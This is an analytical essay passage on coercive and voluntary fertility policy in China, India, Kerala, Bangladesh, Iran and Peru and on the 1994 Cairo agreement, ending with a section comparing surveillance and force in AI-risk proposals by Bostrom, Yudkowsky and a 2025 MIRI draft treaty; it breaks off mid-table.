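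The limit could have harmed many people even if it had little effect on the total number of births. If officials force a woman to abort a pregnancy and give her a permit two years later, they may not change how many children she has.

### The campaign of the 1970s

Nearly everyone in this dispute credits the 1970s campaign with a large share of the decline in Chinese fertility. At least 70 percent of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child limit. The earlier campaign also used coercion, so this timing doesn't show that coercion achieved little in China, as people sometimes conclude. *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* finds it beyond doubt that coercive enforcement played the dominant role in the 1970s decline.

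Provincial records suggest the campaign played a smaller role. Provinces set it up in different years, so economists can compare early starters with late ones. Yi Chen and Yingfei Huang (2020) attribute about half of the fertility decline between 1969 and 1978 to the campaign, or roughly 1.5 children per woman. Another estimate of this kind gives 0.9 children, a little over a quarter of the decline. In 1970s China, one child per woman meant five or six million births a year. A reduction of 0.9 would have prevented about 45 million births if it had applied throughout 1971–79, and about half as many if it had built up steadily. Goodkind's figure for the same period is 73 million.

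None of these estimates separates the effect of the campaign's threats from that of its services. The same workers who kept records of menstrual cycles also handed out free contraceptives, which many women surely wanted. Goodkind attributes at least a third of the fall in fertility to later marriage. Later marriage only postponed some births, which couples then had in the 1980s.

### Eight million operations in India

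India's 1976–77 campaign was short, and its effect is easier to estimate roughly. Couples who came for sterilization in those years typically had about four children, and the wife was usually a little over 30. At the birth rates of the time, an Indian woman of 32 could expect about 1.5 more children. Multiplying that by 8.1 million operations gives about 12 million births averted.

This figure far overstates what force added. Many of these couples would have chosen sterilization anyway, that year or soon after, and the backlash then deterred others. Sterilizations fell to 0.9 million in 1977–78 and recovered to 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 million in the next three years. How much to subtract depends on how many operations would have been done in a normal year.

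| Sterilizations in a normal year | Extra in 1976–77 | Lost in 1977–81 | Net gain | Births averted at 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million (average for 1971–76) | 6.1 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million | 6.5 million |
| 2.6 million (level of 1975–76) | 5.5 million | 4.2 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |

The lower baseline may be fairer, because the Emergency had already begun to raise the figures in 1975–76. But a voluntary programme might have kept growing, which would make the net gain smaller still. The figure of 1.5 births is also uncertain, because it is too low for the young men police rounded up and too high for couples who were already using contraception or were past having children.

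India had about 22 million births a year, so the campaign prevented the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 months of births, spread over more than a decade. The recorded birth rate is consistent with this small effect. It fell from 34.4 per thousand people in 1976 to 33.0 in 1977, but was back up to 33.9 by 1981.

### Did compulsion work?

Demographers on both sides of the dispute over China accept that the 1970s campaign sped up the fall in fertility. They also accept that fertility would have fallen a long way without any limits, as it did in every place they compare with China, including India. They disagree about whether the one-child limit prevented hundreds of millions of further births or very few. The answer depends mostly on how far fertility would have rebounded after 1980 and how far development alone would have lowered it.

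This evidence bears mainly on the fourth step of the argument from emergency, that compulsion would work. Compulsion reduced births in China, at least in the 1970s, under a government that could watch every village and did not have to face voters. In India it reduced them only slightly. Testing the third step, that voluntary means are too slow, requires a comparison with countries that used no force.

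Reducing births is also different from preventing a catastrophe. In the formula for when force is worth using, *r* is the share of the harm that compulsion prevents. For the famines forecast for the 1970s, *r* was tiny even in China. By 1975, the year the Paddocks had named as the year of famine, China's campaign had reduced the population by only 17 million, or less than 2 percent, compared with the path of the sixteen countries.

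## Kerala and fertility decline without compulsion

In 1994 the economist Amartya Sen challenged the claim that voluntary means are too slow, the third step of the argument from emergency. In his essay "Population: Delusion and Reality", in The New York Review of Books, he warned that images of a population "bomb" had led people to look for "emergency solutions". He compared China with Kerala, a state of 29 million people in the far south of India that had never limited births by law.

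| | Kerala | China |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, 1979 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Children per woman, 1991 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Female literacy, around 1990 | 87% | 68% |
| Infant deaths per thousand births, around 1991 | 17 (boys), 16 (girls) | 28 (boys), 33 (girls) |
| Females per male in the population | 1.04 | 0.94 |

The sex ratios and Kerala's literacy rate come from Sen's reply to two readers, also in The New York Review of Books. Kerala's ratio looks slightly better than it should because many of its men were working abroad, but baby girls there were at least as likely to survive as boys, whereas in China they were less likely to.

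Sen's comparison is a good argument against the one-child limit, since fertility fell further in Kerala over the same twelve years. It is a weaker argument against Chinese birth control as a whole, because it starts in 1979, after the coercive campaign of the 1970s had already cut China's fertility by half.

### Schooling, survival and discussion

Sen thought that women who had been to school and could earn money had more say at home and more to lose from another pregnancy. Like Murdoch and Oaten, he thought that parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. People in Kerala had also discussed family size in public for years, and small families had come to seem normal. He called this approach collaboration and contrasted it with policies that override what families want.

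Drèze and Murthi (2000), in *Fertility, Education and Development*, show how much child survival can matter to parents who want a son to look after them in old age. Suppose three in four children reach adulthood, and a couple will accept at most a 5 percent risk of having no adult son. Two sons leave a risk of 0.25², or about 6 percent, so the couple need three, which takes six births on average. If four in five children survive, two sons are enough, which takes four births on average. A couple equally happy with a daughter need only three births in the first case and two in the second.

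Drèze and Murthi then tested the role of education on 326 Indian districts, which held over 96 percent of the population, using the censuses of 1981 and 1991. Their model was

*F*(*d*, *t*) = *α*(*d*) + *β* × *X*(*d*, *t*) + *δ*(*t*) + error,

where *F* is the total fertility rate of district *d* in year *t*. *X* stands for the things they measured, including female and male literacy, poverty, urbanization, caste, religion and the preference for sons. The term *α* captures whatever is permanently different about a district, and *δ* captures any change between the two censuses that all districts shared.

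Fertility was about 0.22 children per woman lower for each additional 10 percentage points of female literacy. Comparing each district only with itself ten years earlier gave the same estimate, but a less precise one, with a margin of error from about 0.07 to 0.37. Long-standing local customs therefore cannot explain the result, but something else that changed alongside literacy still could. Male literacy, poverty and urbanization had no significant relation to fertility.

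In 1991, Kerala's fertility was 1.8 children per woman below that of the average district. By this estimate, its higher female literacy accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.8. Literacy explains much less of the decline over time. In the average district, total fertility fell by 0.7 over the ten years, from 5.1 to 4.4. Female literacy rose by only eight percentage points, enough to lower fertility by about 0.15, and the fall in child deaths accounts for roughly another 0.2. About half of the decline remains unexplained.

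Drèze and Murthi's 2001 version, also called *Fertility, Education, and Development*, identifies women's education and child mortality as the two most important factors. But Bhattacharya, who also linked the two censuses by district in *Economic development, gender inequality, and demographic outcomes*, concluded that general development had mattered most. Literacy, child survival and income tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only two censuses. Later surveys made it harder to credit schooling with the decline, because fertility also fell substantially among Indian women who could not read. A reviewer in The Book Review describes the idea that women's education explains Kerala's decline as "under severe strain".

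Kerala would have been hard to copy in any case. One of the kingdoms that later formed it had promised public schooling in 1817, and some of its large communities passed property down through women. A health minister in Bihar in 1967 could not have recreated those conditions before the next plan. Drèze and Murthi also found that fertility in the four southern states was about 0.45 children per woman lower than in Haryana and Punjab, even after controlling for the other variables in their model.

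### The camps at Ernakulam

Besides building schools, Kerala's government increased the number of its family planning clinics from 238 to 1,688 between 1963 and 1970, according to The Quint, and by 1971 surgeons in the state had performed 417,210 sterilizations and similar operations.

Kerala also pioneered the mass vasectomy camp. Gandotra's *Mass Vasectomy Camp* dates the first large trial to November 1970, in Ernakulam district. At a second camp in July 1971, surgeons operated on about 64,000 men in a month at the town hall, in what The Hindu calls a festive atmosphere. The organizers offered cash and goods worth much more than the normal payment.

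These camps directly prevented few births. If each operation prevented 1.5 births, the rough figure for India's campaign of 1976–77, the July camp prevented about 96,000 over a decade or more. Kerala had some 650,000 births a year, so this was less than two months' worth. All the operations up to 1971 would have prevented about one year's births.

The Hindu's article, an opinion piece, goes further and argues that the camps changed attitudes all over Kerala and were largely responsible for slower population growth after 1971. The camps may have made vasectomy more respectable, but the birth rate had already dropped from about 44 per thousand in the 1950s to 31 in 1971. In the 1970s many people also left to work in the Gulf, which slowed population growth regardless of how many children people wanted.

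A man who didn't go to Ernakulam missed out only on the payment, but officials had targets to meet. *Family Planning Programme* (1972), a parliamentary report by the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee, describes the national programme as free of "force, compulsion or coercion" and, two pages later, as target-oriented and "time-bound".

Payments and rewards continued in Kerala long after the Ernakulam camps. FMES Institute's *A Bizarre Medley* (2023) describes a later two-month drive that raised the payment for women from 145 rupees to 170. Promoters earned 20 rupees for each vasectomy they brought in, and the head of the district with the most operations would win a tour at public expense. Kerala shows that fertility can fall quickly with little force, but these incentives mean it was not a pure test of schooling and free choice. Other states soon copied the camps, and by 1976 officials in the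 north were using the same method with police and threats.

### Tamil Nadu

Neighbouring Tamil Nadu is a better guide to what an ordinary poor state could do. In 1991, an average of about 44 percent of women across its districts could read, compared with 83 percent in Kerala, and more of its villagers were poor. Yet Sen reported that fertility in Tamil Nadu fell from 3.5 children per woman in 1979 to 2.2 in 1991, slightly faster than in Kerala.

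Tamil Nadu's government had promoted birth control energetically for decades. In the late 1950s the state, then called Madras, paid people to accept sterilization, before most of India did. In the 1980s senior officials took a personal interest in the programme, nurses visited villages, and the state gave millions of children free school meals. Deaths before the age of five fell from 127 to 72 per thousand births in ten years. Drèze and Murthi's estimates for literacy and child survival together account for about half of the fertility decline they recorded in Tamil Nadu, much as they do for India as a whole. The state's programme may explain part of the rest.

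That programme relied heavily on sterilization targets, so people in Tamil Nadu, as in Kerala, faced some official pressure. But Tamil Nadu shows that a government could bring fertility close to replacement while most women still could not read.

### Development or contraceptives?

Economists and demographers have debated the same question across the developing world. Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, found that the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in fertility between countries. Access to contraceptives explained very little more. Because a mother of six may tell a surveyor that she always wanted six, he also used questions about whether women wanted another child, and got similar results.

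Kingsley Davis had reached much the same conclusion in 1967, but he responded by looking for stronger pressure on couples to have fewer children. Pritchett warned that a government that sets a population target before couples want small families is likely to violate women's rights in trying to meet it. The governments of China and India both did so.

His 90 percent describes differences between countries, not how many births a programme could prevent. If women in one country want four children and have five, while women in another want two and have three, what women want explains the whole difference between the two countries. A good family planning programme could still prevent one birth per woman in each. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, accepted that social and economic change was very important but rejected his view that programmes had only a small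 effect. Programmes may also change how many children people want, in which case some of their effect appears in his figures as a change in desire.

The best experiment on this took place in Matlab, a poor, flood-prone district of Bangladesh where researchers kept unusually complete records of births and deaths. An unsuccessful first project in 1975 made pills and condoms available throughout one group of villages. Stinson, Phillips and colleagues report in *The demographic impact of the contraceptive distribution project* that contraceptive use peaked at 18 percent within three months and then declined. In the first year of impact, fertility was 10 percent lower than in the comparison villages, but the gap soon faded.

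A much more thorough programme replaced it in 1977. Local women regularly visited married women at home, offered several contraceptive methods, and helped with side effects. The programme also provided health care for mothers and small children. *Family Planning as an Investment in Development* (Joshi and Schultz 2007) compared 141 villages, half of which had the programme. By 1982 fertility was about 15 percent lower in the villages with the programme, and the gap lasted until 1996. Women in the country were having about six children each, so the difference was nearly one child per woman.

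So Davis was right that supply alone achieves little, but a good service achieved considerably more than he expected, even in a place with little schooling or industry. However, the researchers assigned whole blocks of villages instead of choosing each village at random, and the health care may have contributed to the result. Pritchett objected that the Matlab programme spent far more per woman than ordinary programmes could afford. Fertility fell in the comparison villages too, so better services sped up a decline that other changes were also driving.

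Governments also tried to change how many children people wanted. India's posters and radio broadcasts promoted the two-child family for decades. By 1976, according to the American Economic Association, 40 countries had explicit policies to lower fertility. De Silva and Tenreyro (2017) argue in *Population control policies and fertility convergence* that such policies were central to the worldwide decline. Most countries have converged on a little over two children per woman, even though their large differences in income, schooling and urbanization would lead us to expect a much wider spread.

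Their later paper, *The fall in global fertility* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2020), simulates the decline with a model in which parents care about both the usual family size around them and the cost of raising and educating children. In the model, fertility falls much more gradually, and less far, without policies that change this norm. The result depends on how strongly public spending affects norms in the model. Governments may also have spent more where couples were already ready for smaller families. Several of the countries with strong programmes also used pressure, so the result doesn't quite show that voluntary policies worked.

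### Were voluntary means too slow?

Many countries have reached replacement without compulsion, so what remains is how fast they got there.

| Place and period | Children per woman at the start | Children per woman at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1970–78 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.39 |
| Iran, 1988–96 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Thailand, 1970–90 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| Bangladesh, 1975–93 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
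| Tamil Nadu, 1979–91 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| Kerala, 1979–91 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| China, 1979–91 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.07 |

China's campaign of the 1970s produced the fastest fertility decline discussed here, and Sen gives it too little weight. In a 2015 column, reported in Business Standard's *One-child policy not main factor in China's birth control*, he credited China's long decline mainly to women's schooling and jobs and to families' own decisions. That explanation is reasonable for the years after 1980 but doubtful for the 1970s, because most demographers think the campaign mattered a great deal in that decade.

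Fertility fell nearly as fast in Iran as in China, with free contraceptives, support from the clergy, village clinics and a rapid expansion of girls' schooling. A 1993 law withdrew certain benefits for fourth and later children, but Iran had no birth permits or forced operations. Bangladesh is a less clear example of decline without compulsion because it offered payments for sterilization. Thailand had no coercive policy, and its fertility fell to replacement level in about twenty years.

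In 1969 India's planners set a target of cutting the birth rate from 39 per thousand people to 25 within ten to twelve years. Kerala had almost reached that rate by 1981, but India as a whole took until about 2002. The Emergency's sterilization campaign did not help. Drèze and Murthi note that the national birth rate had been falling before the campaign and then stagnated for roughly ten years.

A slower decline in fertility means more people. If fertility falls steadily from 5.8 to 2.7 children per woman over twenty years instead of eight, and the number of women stays the same, a country has about 28 percent more births in those twenty years. That burdens a poor country's schools and clinics. But the case for force depended on those extra births causing a catastrophe. India took much longer than twenty years to complete such a decline, and it fed its larger population without a catastrophe.

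## The 1994 Cairo conference and what followed

In September 1994, 179 governments met in Cairo for the International Conference on Population and Development. They agreed that family planning should not involve coercion and that health workers should no longer have targets for recruiting clients. Many of these governments had set such targets for years, with encouragement from donors. But the agreement was not legally binding. Peru's government endorsed it and within two years was running a sterilization drive with quotas.

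### Bucharest and Mexico City

Governments had already held two large UN conferences on population before Cairo. Ahead of the one in Bucharest in August 1974, American officials wanted numerical goals for slowing population growth in rich and poor countries. According to U.S. State Department papers, many countries liked the idea but hesitated to support it openly. At the conference, Latin American and African delegations argued that economic development would solve their population problems. Delegates replaced the goals with an invitation for countries to try to cut their birth rates by 1985 if they felt the need.

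The United Nations' 1974 *World Population Plan of Action* described the solution to population problems as "above all, socio-economic transformation". It recognized the right of all couples and individuals to decide freely how many children to have, but also each nation's right to set its own population policy "without external interference". A government that overrode its citizens' right could therefore dismiss foreign criticism as interference. China was already limiting births, and India's sterilization campaign began less than two years later. The plan also asked couples to consider their responsibilities to the community, which an official could easily read as a duty to have no more than two children.

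Ten years later in Mexico City, many poorer countries wanted more help with family planning, and the United States had changed its mind. Its delegation called population "neutral as a variable" in development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade* (1994). A policy statement of 13 July 1984, preserved in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)*, says there had been a "demographic overreaction" in the 1960s and 1970s, and that scientific forecasts had to compete with "unsound, extremist scenarios". It blames state control of economies in poor countries and, in rich ones, pessimism about progress. Some of the earlier alarm remained, as the statement also says that rapid population growth made poor countries' problems worse and that time was "not on their side".

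The Reagan administration promised to give no family planning money to any nation that used "forcible coercion". It was also cutting off money to foreign groups that promoted abortion, so women's organizations that opposed forced sterilization but supported legal abortion could accept only the first of these policies. Other governments mostly kept their earlier policies, and in the United Nations' *Mexico City Declaration on Population and Development* (1984) they reaffirmed the principles agreed in Bucharest.

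### The bargain at Cairo

Women's health organizations did the most to change the terms of the debate. The International Women's Health Coalition, based in New York, brought activists from several continents to London in 1992 to draft a common declaration. In January 1994, more than 200 women from about 80 countries met in Rio de Janeiro to prepare for Cairo. Many had campaigned against abuses in their own countries' programmes. American foundations paid for much of this work, and some of the organizers joined their governments' delegations. Nafis Sadik, the Pakistani doctor who ran the UN population fund and the conference, also supported the organizers, as did President Bill Clinton's administration, which had reversed Reagan's policy.

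Many demographers still wanted birth rates to fall faster. In "Seeking Common Ground" (1994), Steven Sinding, John Ross and Allan Rosenfield argued that this did not require targets. They used surveys that measured unmet need, the share of women who want to postpone or avoid pregnancy but use no contraception. Suppose 40 of every 100 married women use contraception and the government wants 55 to do so. If another 20 have an unmet need, serving them would bring the total to 60. In most of the countries they examined, meeting women's own wishes would have raised contraceptive use by more than the official target required.

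This let demographers support voluntary services and still hope for slower population growth. It was somewhat optimistic, because some of those 20 women avoid contraceptives for fear of side effects or because their husbands object. It also offered little where couples wanted large families, as Davis had warned.

Demographers and donors gave up targets for how many people health workers should recruit to family planning, and accepted that family planning would become part of a wider service that included maternity care and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Women's groups accepted that governments could still aim for slower population growth. Governments agreed that abortion should be safe where it was legal and that nobody should promote it as a method of family planning, but women's groups did not win a right to it.

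Disputes over abortion and the definition of the family nearly prevented any agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994). The Vatican recorded a reservation to the whole chapter on reproductive rights. Some feminists disliked the agreement because they feared that population agencies would adopt the language of women's rights and carry on much as before. They included Betsy Hartmann, who had reported the withholding of relief wheat in Bangladesh.

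### What the governments agreed to

The main passage on coercion is paragraph 7.12 of the United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994). It defines the aim of family planning as helping people make informed choices among a full range of safe methods, and adds, "Any form of coercion has no part to play." Governments may have demographic goals, but they should not impose them on providers as "targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients". This rule excludes threats to dismiss health workers who miss a quota, which Bihar made during the Emergency.

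The language on payments is weaker. The programme encourages governments to put "most of their efforts" into education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and penalties. It gives the practical reason that most such schemes had barely affected fertility and some had backfired. India's experience in 1976–77 supports this, but China's in the 1970s does not. The programme also states that a country may not use its lack of development to justify restricting human rights, a principle that holds even if penalties work. Anyone who accepts this principle must reject the argument from emergency when a government cites poverty as the emergency.

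The Programme of Action is not a treaty. The governments said that it created no new human rights and that each country had a sovereign right to carry out the recommendations in line with its own laws and priorities. They asked one another to watch for abuses by family planning staff but set no penalty for a government that ordered such abuses.

A binding treaty might not have done better. China ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980, the same year it announced the one-child limit nationally. The convention gives women "the same rights" as men to decide how many children to have, so a government that restricts men and women equally can claim to obey it.

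### India after targets

In April 1996 India abolished central targets for contraception nationwide. Health workers were supposed to ask families what they needed and plan their work from the answers. Many states instead gave their staff "expected levels of achievement", which worked much like the old targets. Surgeons kept operating in temporary camps, and patients and the people who brought them still received payments. Outlook India reports more than 700 deaths from botched sterilizations between 2009 and 2012. At about four million operations a year, that is roughly one death per 20,000. This rate is much lower than the Shah Commission's figures imply for the Emergency, though both counts probably missed some deaths.

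On 8 November 2014, a surgeon in the state of Chhattisgarh sterilized 83 women in a few hours at a disused private hospital, although government rules allowed him only 30 operations a day. Two days later, surgeons operated on another 54 women at camps nearby. Thirteen of the women died. Local officials told reporters that they still had annual sterilization targets to meet. State officials blamed the deaths on contaminated antibiotic tablets, while post-mortem examinations pointed to infection. If the tablets killed the women, the deaths are weaker evidence against targets, but even then, no surgeon could operate safely at that speed.

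The Supreme Court ruled on sterilization camps on 14 September 2016, in a case brought by Devika Biswas, a health activist who had witnessed the 2012 camp in Araria, Bihar. It told the government to end the camps within three years and to make sure states set no targets, even informal ones. It also required staff to explain the operation and its risks in the patient's own language.

Officials did not fully comply with the ruling. The state order that threatened health workers' pay over male sterilizations came more than three years later, in 2020. In August 2022, four women died after surgeons sterilized 34 in one day at a government health centre in Telangana. But women harmed in a sterilization camp can now rely on a judgment by their own country's highest court, which gives them more than the Cairo agreement did.

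### Peru's quotas

President Alberto Fujimori presented his family planning programme as a way to give poor women choices that rich women already had. Peru's congress legalized sterilization as a contraceptive method in 1995, and the national campaign began the next year. América TeVé's *Corte IDH sentencia a Perú por esterilización forzada a madre que murió* reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights counts more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men sterilized under the programme. Infobae's *Corte IDH condena a Perú por muerte de Celia Ramos* (2026) gives a lower figure for women, 272,028 between 1996 and 2001.

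Both figures include women who chose the operation. Infobae reports that 90 percent acted under pressure, threats or inducements, or without adequate information, but this counts women threatened by nurses together with women who received a poor explanation. The court said only that many operations involved coercion or lacked valid consent.

Health workers had quotas, as in India. In Piura, in the north, the ministry asked 97 doctors to perform 250 sterilizations in four days with one operating theatre. They refused, calling the pressure unethical, but others complied. In the same region in 1997, Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, went to a health post for dental treatment, and staff pressured her into having her tubes tied. The health post lacked the equipment and drugs to treat her severe allergic reaction, and she died 19 days later. El País' *La Corte IDH condena a Perú por un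 plan masivo de esterilizaciones* (2026) reports that staff carried out 14 other sterilizations in the same room that day, within four and a half hours.

In early 1998, after Peru's ombudsman and women's groups had exposed abuses, the health ministry agreed to drop the quotas. It also required two counselling sessions and a 72-hour wait before the operation. By official figures, sterilizations of women fell from 109,689 in 1997 to 25,995 in 1998. Such a steep fall suggests that most of the earlier operations had depended on quotas and haste, though the scandal may also have frightened away some women who wanted the operation.

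The courts have moved much more slowly. Prosecutors dismissed Ramos's death as an accident. They opened an investigation into the programme's leaders in 2002 but closed it several times. In August 2024 a Peruvian court annulled the indictment of Fujimori, who died the next month. That October, the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Peru had violated the rights of five women it had sterilized.

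The Inter-American Court went further in a 2025 judgment, announced in March 2026. It held Peru responsible for Ramos's death and called the sterilizations part of a "massive" state policy. The court ordered Peru to pay her family about $340,000, according to the Associated Press' *Human rights court orders Peru to pay compensation* (2026). It also ordered a public apology, new rules on informed consent and an investigation of those responsible, and it barred Peru from dropping the case on the grounds that it was too old.

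On 22 October 2026, Peruvian prosecutors applied time limits to a case of forced sterilizations. *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* (Jara, 2026) describes their 6,100-page file, which names 4,172 victims and 52 suspects. The prosecutors accepted that staff had systematically sterilized people without consent in 22 of Peru's 24 departments, and that this was a crime against humanity. According to Amnesty International USA's *Peru* (2026), they relied on a 2024 law that applies time limits even to crimes against humanity if they took place before July 2002. The victims' lawyers have asked the Inter-American Court to respond. Its judgments bind Peru, but it depends on the Peruvian government to carry them out.

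### American aid law and China

Peru's abuses also led the US Congress to ban targets in family planning projects that received American aid. The ban was part of an amendment by Todd Tiahrt, a Republican from Kansas, which Congress adopted in October 1998. The projects could not give health workers quotas for births or clients, or reward them for meeting such quotas. They could not pay people to accept contraception, or refuse food or other benefits to anyone who declined. They also had to explain the risks of each method in terms people could understand. Planners could still use numerical estimates to draw up budgets.

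The amendment was narrower than the Cairo agreement but easier to enforce, because the aid agency had to report violations to Congress within 60 days and could withdraw the money. The amendment did not apply to programmes that governments paid for themselves, so it could not have stopped most of what happened in Peru, India or China. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency and cancelled most of its family planning projects, which left much less aid for the amendment to cover.

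China endorsed the Cairo agreement too, but kept the one-child limit for another 21 years. It did allow some experiments. In 1998 the UN population fund began working in 32 Chinese counties on the condition that officials there drop birth quotas and targets for contraceptive use. Couples in those counties could choose their own contraceptives, but they still had to pay a heavy fee for an unauthorized child. An American team visited in 2002 and found no evidence that the fund had knowingly supported coercion, but the Bush administration still withheld $34 million from the fund.

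### Did Cairo cost family planning its money?

Governments at Cairo estimated that their programme would cost $17 billion in 2000, including $10.2 billion for family planning. They expected donors to provide $5.7 billion of the total, but donors gave less than half of that. By the UN's count, family planning's share of population aid fell from more than half in 1995 to about 5 percent in 2007, partly because spending on HIV grew so much. Family planning aid also fell by roughly half in dollars.

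Critics, including Sinding by the 2000s, blame Cairo for some of this. They argue that family planning lost its advocates once it became one item in a long list of health services, and that donors lost interest when nobody spoke of a population crisis. They point to Kenya, where fertility fell from about eight children per woman in the late 1970s to under five in 1998 and then stopped falling for several years.

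Defenders of Cairo reply that donors would have had to pay for HIV treatment anyway, since AIDS was killing about two million people a year by the mid-2000s. The US Congress also cut family planning aid by about a third in 1996, largely because of the domestic abortion dispute. Governments that neglected family planning were ignoring the budget they had approved at Cairo, which gave it the largest share. The critics are probably right that the end of alarm about population growth made the cuts easier, but AIDS and American politics explain more of them.

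The loss of funding mattered to women who could not get contraceptives, but it does not justify bringing back quotas. India's fertility fell from 3.4 children per woman in 1992–93 to 2.0 in 2019–21. Most of that decline came after the central government ended its targets, though states had unofficial targets, which makes this an imperfect test of whether fertility falls without quotas. Kenya's fertility also began falling again.

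In 2012 donors meeting in London promised $2.6 billion for family planning and set a goal of 120 million more contraceptive users in the poorest countries by 2020. The number of users rose by about 60 million. Some women's groups feared that officials would turn the goal into quotas for clinics. A global goal like this is compatible with the Cairo agreement as long as nobody divides it among health workers and punishes those who fall short.

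## Surveillance and force in AI risk proposals

Some people who warn about superintelligence have written plans for preventing it, and a few of those plans involve surveillance or military force. The proposals range in severity from having AI companies invite outside experts into their offices to allowing one country to bomb another's data centre. Like the birth-control programmes, the proposals differ in what happens to someone who refuses. They also differ in how many people a government would need to watch.

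### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

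Bostrom imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments, but the secret would leak. They would then have to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. He called this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

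Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

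The remedy depends on the danger. If a new weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, the world would mainly need stronger global governance. Near-total surveillance becomes necessary when individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Suppose that *N* people are able to make a weapon, that a share *p* of them would use it, and that police stop a share *s* of the attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is then

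*N* × *p* × (1 − *s*).

If ten million people are able to carry out an attack and one in a million of them is willing, ten will try. Stopping 90 percent of them still leaves one attack. If a single attack could kill billions, even a 1 percent chance of one would be alarming, and the police would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to get the risk that low.

Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" that might do this. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send police. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output.

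He does not seem to have meant this as a blueprint, judging by the mocking names. He warned that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power, and that building it would be risky even if the builders never meant to misuse it. As a safeguard, he suggested requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the system. He called his hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false, and he said his paper did not settle whether more surveillance would be desirable. For dangerous biology, he also listed much narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies.

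Bostrom's main examples are nuclear and biological. Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips, so few actors can do it, and a government that wanted to stop them could watch data centres instead of people. If someone found a way to build superintelligence on a home computer, a huge number of people could do it, and Bostrom's case for watching everybody would apply.

### Yudkowsky on lawful force

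Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and make no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

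Opponents have often shortened Yudkowsky's proposal to a call for bombing or "nuking" data centres. He replies that he meant a strike by states, with conventional weapons, to enforce an existing ban after diplomacy had failed. Before the TIME article, he had made an off-the-cuff remark imagining a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the remark and apologized.

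Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an essay in April 2026, after someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He admits that his treaty is "an invocation of force", but argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Lawful force, he says, comes from a short list of known sources whose rules anyone can learn, so someone who pays his taxes does not expect to be shot.

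He also argues that individual violence could not prevent superintelligence. If an attacker ruined one company, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers. Only a worldwide ban would work, and only governments can impose one. Some readers concluded that he would approve of terrorism if it did work. He denied this and pointed to an older essay of his arguing that people should not trust themselves to break moral rules for a good end.

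Law does differ from private violence, but a particular law can still be unjust. Yudkowsky concedes this, giving the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest. Chinese couples, too, generally knew what officials would do if they had a child without a permit. The people whom an airstrike would kill might have had no way to avoid it, since a technician on the night shift, for example, does not decide whether her government signs a treaty.

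Yudkowsky would accept very large risks to enforce the ban. If North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret data centre with stolen chips and ignored every warning, he would want other countries to destroy the data centre. He thinks North Korea probably would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would want the strike to go ahead despite the risk.

Yudkowsky argues that a ban need not bring a world tyranny, and points to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building them, and they were wrong. This is good evidence that governments can restrict a dangerous technology without controlling everybody's daily life, but weaker evidence that they can stop it completely, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. That matters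 because Yudkowsky believes that a single superintelligence would be fatal.

### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a ban in fifteen articles of treaty text. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI models.

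The main limits apply to compute, measured by the number of arithmetical operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer must disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
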